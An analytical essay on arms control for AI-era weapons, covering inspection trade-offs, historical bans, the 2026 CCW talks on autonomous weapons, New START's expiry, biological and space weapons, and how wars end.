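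Whether a treaty on a new weapon is feasible depends on how clear the rule is, whether states can control their own forces well enough to obey it, whether they can check on each other, and how many of them have to join. Total bans have done better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Early in the Second World War, for example, Britain and Germany both held back from bombing each other's cities. That restraint ended after German bombers strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then launched the Blitz.

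Fear of retaliation seems to matter more than a treaty's legal status. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Great powers have a strong reason for restraint because their opponents can usually retaliate in kind, but one accident may end that restraint.

### Inspections that reveal too much

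States rarely limit their weapons, even though letting inspectors in could dispel fears of secret cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states often refuse inspections because inspectors who see enough to check a treaty may also see enough to help an attacker.

In their model, state B might build a weapon, and state A offers B a reward for not doing so. Leaving out some details, B will keep the deal if

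[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *R* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *k* is the cost to B of trying to build the weapon, *λ* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and *G* is what B gains if it does. *R* is the reward that B loses if A finds out about the attempt. A always finds out about a successful attempt, because B then has the weapon. If the attempt has not succeeded, A detects it with probability *τ*.

Suppose that *k* is 0.2, *λ* is 0.1, *G* is 10 and *R* is 2. Cheating is then worth 0.8 to B before any punishment, and the expected punishment is 0.2 + 1.8*τ*. B will keep the deal only if *τ* is at least one third. If A's spies and satellites catch only 20% of attempts, B has to admit inspectors for the deal to hold.

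Suppose that inspections good enough to catch more than 50% of attempts would also show A where B's air defences are, which would tempt A to attack. Inspections that catch between 33% and 50% would then work. But if A would already be tempted at 30%, no level is both revealing enough for A and safe enough for B. The two states will then go on arming, although both would have preferred a treaty.

Iraq was in a similar position before the 2003 war. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, particularly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that guarded him. The CIA had reportedly used earlier inspections to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the invasion.

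The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how careful design can help. Early American proposals for "anytime, anywhere" inspections alarmed the Soviet Union, and eventually American officials too. The two sides settled on more limited inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others. Both armed forces valued the missiles they gave up, so states can sometimes agree to limit weapons they want. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

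*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies make inspection difficult. It considers how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. A treaty needs closer inspection when the uses look alike, and inspectors will come across many other secrets when the technology is widely used.

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies. Navies use ships for many purposes, but battleships are easy to tell from cargo ships, so the great powers could limit battleships in 1922 and rely on spies to count them. Plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, but they are separate from most other military and industrial work, so many states have accepted inspectors inside them. The worst case, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", is a technology that is widely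 used and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. They place cyberweapons, drones and modern biotechnology in this zone, and expect military AI to belong there too.

A technology can move between these groups. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for spacecraft and warheads. By the early 1970s, its nuclear missiles were in silos, while its space rockets were still on open pads. American negotiators then stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

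### How early bans fared

AI may produce weapons that no armed force has yet used widely, so the most relevant treaties are those that banned a weapon early. The 1899 Hague peace conference produced three such declarations, and several more bans have followed.

| Ban | What it forbade | Whether it held | How much states wanted the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration on balloons, 1899 | Dropping explosives from balloons or similar craft, for five years | It lapsed, and Germany, France and Russia did not renew it in 1907 | A great deal, once aircraft could carry bombs |
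| Hague declaration on gas, 1899 | Shells whose sole purpose was to spread harmful gas | No, it collapsed in the First World War | A great deal, once the war reached stalemate |
| Hague declaration on bullets, 1899 | Bullets that expand or flatten in the body | Largely, including in both world wars | Little, except in Britain |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or elsewhere in space | No known breach, but no great-power war has tested it | Little |
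| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons | The Soviet Union broke it in secret, but there is no confirmed use by a member in a war between states | Little in Washington, a great deal in Moscow |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently | No known breach, including in wartime | Little |

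The gas declaration had a loophole because it covered only projectiles. In Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in April 1915, troops released the gas from canisters. But both sides were soon firing gas shells, which the declaration plainly forbade, so better drafting would probably not have saved it. Germany had turned to gas hoping to win the war, and nobody knew beforehand how useful it would be.

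A nuclear weapon in orbit is a poor substitute for a missile in a silo, because it passes over its target only at certain times and is expensive to maintain. It would also have been easy to detect. Vaynman and Volpe quote a 1966 American report which found that the Soviet Union would have great difficulty concealing bombs in orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty did not require inspections of satellites. In 1969 the Soviet Union deployed a missile that came close to violating the treaty. The missile could send a warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it completed a circuit, but there is no sign that the Soviet Union ever put a nuclear warhead in space this way.

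Later talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. By then a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and the two sides could not agree on whether the American Space Shuttle counted as a weapon.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest failure in peacetime. President Nixon had already given up the American programme in 1969, and the treaty provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official texts, yet soon after signing it, Soviet leaders set up a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. The West learned the programme's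 scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

All three theories help explain this failure. Soviet leaders valued the weapons, and a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that grows anthrax for war. One lesson is that a treaty is only as strong as the commitment of the member that most wants the weapon. American indifference to biological weapons was not evidence of what Soviet leaders intended.

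The laser protocol also has no inspections, but it forbids use rather than possession, and military doctors would soon notice soldiers with burned retinas. Armies had not come to depend on blinding lasers. The United States cancelled one in the month that negotiators adopted the protocol, and China had offered another for sale earlier that year, so the ban may have stopped a market from forming. Even so, armies lost little by giving up these lasers, because a soldier who can aim one at an enemy can usually shoot him.

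The bans that held in wartime all concerned weapons that few armed forces wanted, so it is hard to say how much the treaties achieved. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, is more sceptical. Drawing on the strategist Colin Gray, it argues that hostile states will not limit weapons they consider critical, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep an agreement alive. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports both points. The United States did accuse Moscow of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1980s, but the only formal remedy was a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The INF Treaty is a partial counterexample, since the missiles mattered to both sides and inspectors watched their destruction, but it was a peacetime treaty between two states and covered large physical objects.

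### Weapons that nobody can name yet

AI makes the problem harder if it greatly speeds up research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if AI systems took over AI research, improved very rapidly, and then fitted a century of technological progress into a decade. The paper predicts that this progress would include new weapons. Some are easy to imagine, such as drones the size of insects. One for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. Others may be weapons that nobody has thought of yet, just as almost nobody had thought of nuclear weapons in 1925.

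Treaties can take many years to negotiate and bring into force. Negotiators began work on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1980, took about 12 years to finish it, and saw it take effect in 1997. The Outer Space Treaty was unusually quick, taking effect 16 months after the superpowers proposed their drafts. If research ran at ten times its present speed, those 16 months would produce about 13 years of progress at today's pace, and the 17 years the Chemical Weapons Convention took would produce 170. AI might help diplomats find a deal sooner, but Forethought doubts that even superintelligence would necessarily make negotiations much faster.

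This is one of its answers to the suggestion that governments should wait for a well-behaved superintelligence to solve such problems. Another is that some dangerous weapons could arrive before an AI that can manage them. States are also setting precedents now, and these can last, as with the Outer Space Treaty, which has changed very little in almost 60 years.

In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) doubts that states will agree on binding rules for AGI. States have made treaties about chemicals, pathogens and nuclear material, but they have only voluntary norms for cyberattacks and no international controls on automation. Dumbacher expects AGI, as an information technology, to follow the pattern of cyberattacks and automation. This is a good reason to doubt that a treaty could control military AI in general, but a weaker objection to treaties on physical weapons that AI helps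 to invent, since someone still has to make the drone or pathogen.

### Rules about effects

Negotiators can ban weapons they can't yet describe by forbidding certain effects or purposes. The Biological Weapons Convention covers harmful agents "whatever their origin or method of production" unless they have a peaceful justification. It therefore forbids weapons made from pathogens that AI might design, although nobody in 1972 could have described them. The laser protocol likewise bans lasers based on their intended use and sets no limit on their power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the protocol as a precedent for dealing with a new technology. The comparison is weak because states would want superintelligence far more than they wanted blinding lasers.

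Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest that, for technologies in the dead zone, states should try to manage behaviour instead of capabilities. A state can often see what a rival has done even when it can't see what the rival owns. They acknowledge that this lets a state respond only after the damage is done. That might be acceptable for a drone attack on a power station, but it would be far too late for an engineered pandemic.

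Lamberth and Scharre describe an almost opposite approach, regulating features that an outsider can see. To prevent swarms of small drones that choose their own targets, a treaty could ban all small armed drones, however simple their software. If it banned only drones that choose their own targets, a state could install new software as soon as the inspectors had left. The broader ban is easier to check, but armed forces would have to give up more, and it would not cover later inventions.

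Governments could also try to make military AI easier to recognise. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would give military systems distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies would have a reason to join, since governments might pay more for compliant systems and shut other firms out of the market. But a state that meant to cheat could leave out the watermark, so the cartel seems more likely to prevent accidental confusion than to stop a secret programme.

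### Lists that can grow

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, and it also lists particular chemicals that members have to declare and open to inspection. In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent, which the general ban covered but the list did not. Members agreed to add Novichok agents to the list in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. That is fast for diplomacy, but if progress were ten times faster than today, the same delay would allow more than 22 years' worth of progress at today's pace.

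A small standing body might act faster. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement on superintelligence proposes a technical body that would update thresholds as technology changes, under an executive council that could modify the agreement itself. At first, the council's only members would be the United States and China. The draft limits AI development rather than weapons, but a weapons treaty could use the same structure. Two members can decide quickly, but either can block a decision, and a country that had just invented a weapon would have a strong reason to block limits on it.

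Leaving the decision to experts would avoid this problem, but Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that governments may disagree with an expert council about which risks matter, see its power as a threat to their sovereignty, and refuse to join. Finke recommends limiting AI for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

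Finke suggests that members give four months' notice before withdrawing, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken to date. Members could then leave in time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. The same reasoning would apply to a treaty on weapons. But a short notice period gives the remaining members less warning when a member decides to leave.

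As a compromise, the body could add a weapon to the list provisionally, for perhaps a year, unless a large majority of members objected. Some countries treat newly invented drugs this way, banning them at once while officials decide on permanent rules. Great powers would probably demand a veto even over a temporary ban. They might accept a weaker version in which listing a weapon only obliged members to declare and discuss it.

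### Promises made in advance

States could also agree now on what they will do when research speeds up. Forethought suggests "if... then" agreements, which take effect only after a defined event. Its examples are mainly about space, such as limits on claiming resources there that would apply only once an intelligence explosion had begun. It also suggests agreeing on what would count as the start of that explosion, for instance the point when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. An agreement on weapons could then require its signatories to consult one another about new weapons and to delay deploying any for six months.

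The best time to make such promises is before anyone knows who will be ahead. Forethought points out that a state should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of having all of it. Once one state has pulled ahead, it no longer has this reason to share and may break a promise it made earlier, which is the commitment problem again. Forethought hopes that AI could help, for example if each side could prove that its automated forces would obey the treaty. Nobody has built a system that can prove this, and each side would still have to trust that the other had no forces outside the system.

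The trigger could also cause disputes. If AI wrote nearly all of a company's code but people still chose the experiments, rivals could disagree about whether AI was doing half the labour. Simpler triggers, such as a public test result or a request from any two members, would be harder to dispute. A false alarm would do little harm if members' only immediate duty was to meet.

A promise to delay deployment restricts states less than a ban on research, and it is easier to check because troops have to train with a weapon and move it to their bases. It would also extend the period in which a ban is most achievable because, as Lamberth and Scharre note, states may find it easier to give up weapons that their armed forces do not yet rely on.

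The pause in nuclear testing that began in November 1958 is a useful precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing without a treaty, and the pause lasted almost three years. In September 1961 the Soviet Union began a long series of tests that it had prepared in secret. A state could similarly use a delay in deployment to build up a stockpile, so the promise to delay would also have to cover large-scale production. In 1963 the same three governments agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests, which they could not reliably detect without inspectors on each other's soil.

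## Where agreements on autonomous, nuclear, biological and space weapons stand

No treaty yet limits autonomous weapons specifically, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026. Older treaties ban biological weapons and the stationing of nuclear weapons in orbit, but neither provides for inspections of laboratories or satellites.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

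An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A drone might, for example, search a stretch of coast for landing craft and attack any it finds. Armed forces would have a strong reason to use such weapons in a great-power war, because an enemy can jam the radio link a remote pilot needs. They have already used semi-autonomous, AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

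The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 members, including the United States, China and Russia. Members add a protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. The laser protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Members decide by consensus, so one member can block a new protocol.

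In September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts agreed on a set of "elements" for a possible agreement. Under these elements, people always remain responsible for an attack, and states should operate autonomous weapons under a responsible human command, limit the types of target and the area and length of each operation, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too readily.

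The elements are not binding, and they are weaker than an earlier draft. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft from that December, would have prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". It also said that a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, for instance by learning during the operation. The International Committee of the Red Cross complained that a ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was left out of the final text, 日本時事新聞 reported. France listed the limit on self-modification among the missing points at a meeting that month, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

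### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met from 16 November to decide what to do with these elements. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, proposed two years of negotiations on a legally binding protocol. Most members supported negotiations, but the conference could not adopt an agenda because Russia objected on the first day.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened over the last two days. On Friday it became a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Supporters then accepted an agreement with both binding and non-binding parts. By 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer guaranteed a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions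 and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., the mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions.

The experts will meet for ten days in 2027 and ten in 2028. They will then report to the CCW's members and recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. Switzerland called this a "significant step forward", according to the legal news site Jurist. That description has some merit, because the experts previously only had to collect elements of an agreement and now have to write it. But every stage still needs consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding text in 2028, as they could in 2026.

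### Who wants a treaty and who does not

Russia argues that the law of war already covers weapons that use AI, and that nobody has given a convincing reason for more restrictions. It accepts that humans should control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. It also thinks that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

The United States agrees with the last argument and prefers guidelines. In a working paper of 4 November, it said that states can revise a non-binding text as technology changes and follow it without waiting for ratification. It proposed finishing a first version by the end of 2029. The point about revision is a good one, since a treaty that takes years to amend could soon be out of date. But a government can also abandon a guideline without notice, and would have strong reasons to do so in a war.

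China has avoided taking a clear side. It told the September meeting that it supported developing rules for new technologies, and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. In October it abstained when a UN General Assembly committee voted to call on the CCW's members to move to negotiations. A Chinese proposal from 2022 listed several traits of unacceptable autonomous weapons, including that nobody can switch them off and that they evolve beyond human expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a ban based on this description would restrict China very little.

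The October vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. The number of states that support a treaty depends on how support is defined. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) lists 130 states that have at some time favoured a binding agreement, but only 76 that were ready to negotiate on the experts' text.

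Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft protocol within a year. They argued that the experts had discussed the open questions for long enough and should settle them while negotiating. Austria also fears that existing law will lose its force if each country interprets it for itself. The Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for similar prohibitions (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

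Several states with intermediate positions care most about keeping the great powers in the talks. South Korea wants all major states to take part. India opposes a parallel set of rules outside the CCW and wants to avoid stigmatising new technology. Britain, France and Germany suggested negotiating first and deciding later whether the result would be legally binding. The conference eventually did something close to this, but avoided the word "negotiate".

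### What rules on autonomous weapons would change in a war

A protocol based on the September elements would do little to protect data centres. The elements do not cover a weapon if the people planning the attack choose the specific target and the time. A data centre is a fixed building whose position the attacker knows, so the protocol would usually not cover a missile or drone sent to hit it, even if the weapon steered itself all the way.

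The rules would matter more where weapons have to search for their targets. In a war over Taiwan, an autonomous drone hunting warships in a part of the strait that merchant ships had left would probably comply. In a crowded port, the same drone might mistake a ferry for a troop carrier, so its commander would have to limit the area it searched or the types of target it could attack. The ban the Red Cross wants would go further by keeping autonomous drones from hunting soldiers in the streets of Taipei, where many of the people they found would be civilians.

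Limits on time and area would also make accidental escalation less likely. A drone that stops searching after two hours cannot sink a neutral ship the next day. If commanders can switch their weapons off, a ceasefire can take effect as soon as they receive the order.

Compliance with an agreement on autonomous weapons would be very hard to check. Software can change after an inspection, and investigators examining wreckage might not be able to tell whether a person or a program had chosen the target. States would have to rely mainly on patterns of behaviour, such as repeated attacks on civilian vehicles after an enemy had jammed the drones' radio links.

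Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to look outside the CCW. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions have done this before, leaving the consensus talks to write their own treaties in 1997 and 2008. The United States, China and Russia have joined neither treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they wanted mines to defend their borders.

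A separate treaty on autonomous weapons might still discourage some exports and affect what America's allies were willing to do alongside the United States. But it would not restrict any of the main armies in a war between great powers that had not joined it. In such a war, a weaker protocol that the United States and China both joined could save more lives than a strict one that they ignored. However, the text might become so weak that joining it changed nothing, and the September elements are already close to that point.

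### Human control of nuclear weapons

States have found it easier to agree on whether a machine should ever decide to launch a nuclear weapon. On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Britain, France and the United States had made a broader commitment in 2022 that also covered actions critical to informing such a decision. Russia did not join either statement.

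The statement by Biden and Xi rules out a system that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but it leaves both countries free to use AI to interpret radar and satellite data, estimate whether an attack is under way and suggest a response. A president who has ten minutes to decide, and whose only information comes from such a system, is formally in control but may have little basis for disagreeing with it. The 2022 commitment at least requires people to be involved in producing the information that the decision depends on.

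Neither statement is a treaty or includes a way to verify compliance, and a nuclear power would be very unlikely to open its command system to inspectors. The promise to keep humans in control is believable mainly because no leader wants a faulty program to start a nuclear war.

That motive could weaken if a leader feared being killed in a first strike. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if an attack had killed the leadership. Perimeter reportedly kept a human crew involved, but it shows why a state might want some automation. Fear of a rival's superintelligence could create the same pressure, since a leader might expect a disabling attack too fast for people to answer.

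A UN General Assembly resolution in late 2025 urged nuclear-armed states to keep command systems that use AI under human control. More than 110 states supported it, while the United States and Russia voted against. Their votes suggest that the nuclear powers would rather state the principle themselves than let other countries define what it requires, but do not show that either country plans to automate a launch.

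In a war, the principle would prevent a launch that no person had ordered, but not a deliberate launch or a human mistake. A more useful agreement might require people to confirm any AI warning of an attack with data from a second, independent set of sensors. Nobody could verify compliance with that either, but it would address the more likely failure, which is a person ordering a launch because of a false warning.

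### After New START

New START, which capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. In September 2025 President Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. When the treaty ended, President Trump rejected an extension and called for a new, better treaty. Russia's foreign minister said the following week that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

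This kind of conditional promise depends on each side knowing what the other is doing. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year and required regular exchanges of data. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Satellites can still be used to count missile silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads on each missile, and both countries can add stored warheads to missiles that aren't fully loaded.

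The limit of 1,550 warheads would probably have saved few lives in an all-out nuclear war, because that many are enough to destroy every large city in either country. It also left out shorter-range nuclear weapons, which a state losing a conventional war might use first. Its main value was in peacetime, when each side could plan for a known number of enemy warheads and didn't have to build more to guard against its worst guess. Without that knowledge, both may build larger arsenals and assign warheads to targets that they would once have spared, perhaps including large data centres.

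China was never part of New START. It has refused three-way talks with the United States and Russia because it says its arsenal is much smaller. By 2025 estimates, China had about 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia had more than 5,000 each, including retired ones. But China's stockpile is growing quickly, and American officials are reluctant to accept a limit designed for one rival when they may have to deter two.

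### Biological weapons

The United States, China and Russia all belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Geneva Protocol bans the use of biological weapons in war. But the convention has no system for verifying compliance. Members spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss violations and expose the secrets of its drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

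Members set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the convention, with verification as one of its topics. The group has moved slowly. Its ninth session ended on 21 August 2026 with only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Six days later, officials circulated a seventh revision of the group's draft report, with one session left.

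In September 2025, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain how it would work. An AI system could plausibly search scientific papers, equipment orders, job advertisements and satellite images for signs of a hidden programme. It might also help investigators judge whether somebody had engineered the pathogen behind an outbreak.

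Such a search could not prove a laboratory guilty, because secret weapons laboratories are rare and even a low error rate could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of the world's 20,000 relevant laboratories secretly work on weapons. A system that flags 80% of those 10 and 1% of the others would produce 8 true alarms and about 200 false ones, so only about one flagged laboratory in 26 would be guilty. This would still help inspectors greatly, since they would have some 200 places to visit instead of 20,000. But the convention has no inspectors, and a government accused on the basis of a rival's AI search could deny the charge.

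States would also have to trust the system. If American companies built it, China might suspect that it was collecting commercial secrets or could be made to produce false accusations. Several governments could run the same open program on agreed data and compare the results, though a cheating state would try to keep incriminating evidence out of that data.

Better verification would matter most before a war, when a secret programme still has to recruit staff and build stocks. During a war, a great power might hesitate to release a contagious disease that could spread to its own people. A state that had secretly vaccinated its forces would have less to fear, so unexplained vaccine production is one sign inspectors should look for.

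### Weapons in space

The Outer Space Treaty bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit, as well as military bases and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies. But it does not ban conventional weapons in orbit, missiles fired from the ground at satellites, or nuclear missiles that pass through space on the way to a target.

American officials have said since February 2024 that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites from orbit. Russia denies it. In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a UN Security Council resolution reaffirming the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it, arguing that it should have covered all weapons in space.

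In a 1962 test, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon about 400 km above the Pacific, and the lingering radiation disabled roughly a third of the satellites then in low orbit. Thousands of satellites are in low orbit today, and ships, aircraft, farmers and emergency services in every country depend on them. An attacker would also lose its own satellites in nearby orbits, so such weapons would appeal mainly to a state that relied on satellites less than its enemy did.

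The treaty would not reliably prevent such an explosion. A state could comply by keeping the weapon on the ground, then launch it during a war. The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty forbids nuclear explosions in space, but China never signed it, and the United States has held that it does not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war. The ban on stationing nuclear weapons in orbit does at least give other states warning of an attack, since they can detect a rocket launch.

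The other main dispute is about conventional weapons in space. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defence, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit. A 1972 treaty with Moscow had banned space-based missile defences, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002. China and Russia object that Golden Dome would turn space into a battlefield. Since 2008 they have proposed a treaty against placing any weapon in space. The United States answers that their draft has no means of verification and would allow the ground-launched anti-satellite missiles that China and Russia have both tested.

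Those tests are the easiest part of the problem to limit. China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007 and Russia did the same in 2021, and each left more than a thousand pieces of debris large enough to track. In 2022 the United States promised not to carry out such tests with missiles, and more than 30 countries have since made the same promise, but China and Russia have not. The promise does not cover wartime use. A UN working group on preventing an arms race in space has until 2028 to recommend broader measures, and it also makes decisions by consensus.

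### Which rules bind the great powers

| Rule | Legally binding? | Which great powers accept it | Whether others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements on autonomous weapons, 2026 | No | United States, China, Russia | Hardly at all, because the rules depend on software and orders |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | No | United States, China | No |
| New START's limits | Not since February 2026 | Russia, if the United States also keeps to them | Missiles and bombers yes, warheads no |
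| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | United States, China, Russia | Poorly, without inspectors |
| Ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Yes | United States, China, Russia | Others can see a satellite but not always what is in it |
| Promise not to test missiles by destroying satellites, 2022 | No | United States | Yes, radar can track the debris |

Among these agreements, the legally binding ones are not always easier to verify. The rule that outsiders can check most easily is a voluntary promise, and nobody can verify compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons well. When a rule depends on trust, legal force matters mostly because it makes the rule slower to abandon. A state must give three months' notice to leave the Biological Weapons Convention and a year's notice to leave the Outer Space Treaty, and either notice would warn its rivals.

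The CCW goes further. A member must give a year's notice to leave the convention or one of its protocols, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over. If the United States, China and Russia had all joined a protocol on autonomous weapons, none of them could lawfully leave it during a war with another. Washington prefers guidelines, which would not provide this protection.

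## Points at which a war over AI could stop

A treaty on weapons might limit a war, but to end it the two sides would have to find a point at which both preferred to stop. Strachan (2026) notes in *How do wars end* that scholars have studied this process, which they call war termination, less than the causes of war. He adds that even wars fought for unconditional surrender end with some negotiation.

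Fred Iklé, later a senior Pentagon official, argued in *Every War Must End* (1971) that leaders who go to war need a plan for ending it. In a preface quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Every War Must End* (2013), he warned the United States against fighting merely to show resolve, and against bombing targets whose destruction would not defeat the enemy's forces. Destroying an AI training site would rarely defeat an army, so a government that ordered such a strike would need another plan for ending the war. Escalation may not end it either. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of Iklé, the atomic bombs helped to end the war with Japan, but Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War backfired.

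### Focal points and distrust

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling (1980) studied how people reach agreement when they can barely communicate. He asked people in Connecticut where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without having arranged a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. In another game, two commanders had to divide a map without talking, and they would clash unless they drew the same line. Most people drew it along the only river. Nearly all the others drew lines that matched no one else's, so they would have clashed.

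A focal point is an outcome that adversaries can settle on because both see that it stands out. A river can be one, because an army that retreats to it can stop there without seeming ready to retreat further. Schelling concluded that limits in war have to differ in kind from the alternatives. Both sides in the Second World War could recognise a rule of "no gas", whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much and against whom. The side that does worse may accept an unfair focal point because it can't think of another that the enemy would recognise.

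Even if both sides can see where to stop, they may keep fighting if neither trusts the other to stay there. *How Wars End* (Reiter, 2010) starts from the idea that states demand less as their losses grow and victory becomes less likely. But a state that expects its enemy to recover and attack again may fight for total victory despite its losses. Reiter counts about a quarter of wars between 1815 and 1992 as ending with one side conquering the other or replacing its government, according to a review by the political scientist Branislav Slantchev. Wars may stop short of that because total victory looks hopeless or not worth the losses, because one side captures land that makes it safer, or because an outside power enforces the settlement.

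Slantchev asks why states need to fight to get these things, since they could divide the land or invite the outside power beforehand. Reiter's theory doesn't fully answer this, but it does show why a war over AI would be hard to end. Neither of two nuclear powers could expect to conquer the other, so the commitment problem that started the war would remain when they began to negotiate.

### The line in Korea

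North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and within a year each side had tried to conquer the whole peninsula and failed. The boundary between them had been the 38th parallel, which two American officers picked from a map in 1945. It followed no river or mountain range, but both sides knew it by 1951.

When truce talks opened that July, the Chinese and North Koreans wanted to return to the parallel. The American-led UN Command had mostly advanced beyond it and wanted a line farther north, as Boose (2000) recounts in *The Korean War Truce Talks*. On 27 November they agreed on the line where the armies then stood, which was just as easy to recognise. The agreement depended on settling everything else within 30 days. They missed the deadline, but both sides tacitly extended it, according to ARSOF History, a US Army history site. The line hardly moved until the last weeks of the war.

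The Korean War armistice did not come until 27 July 1953, after 158 meetings, according to Prologue Magazine's *Korean War Armistice Agreement, 1953* (2003). The main obstacle was the fate of prisoners. The UN Command held more than 170,000 and reported in April 1952 that only 70,000 wanted to go home. President Truman refused to send the rest back by force. This dispute prolonged the war by 15 months, during which the UN side suffered 125,000 casualties and its enemies more than 250,000, according to a U.S. Army history.

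Reiter explains the delay as a commitment problem, since returning every prisoner would have given North Korea and China more soldiers for a new attack. Slantchev knows of no evidence that American leaders reasoned this way. Boose argues more convincingly that Truman remembered the Soviet prisoners whom the Allies sent home after 1945, many of whom went to prison or died.

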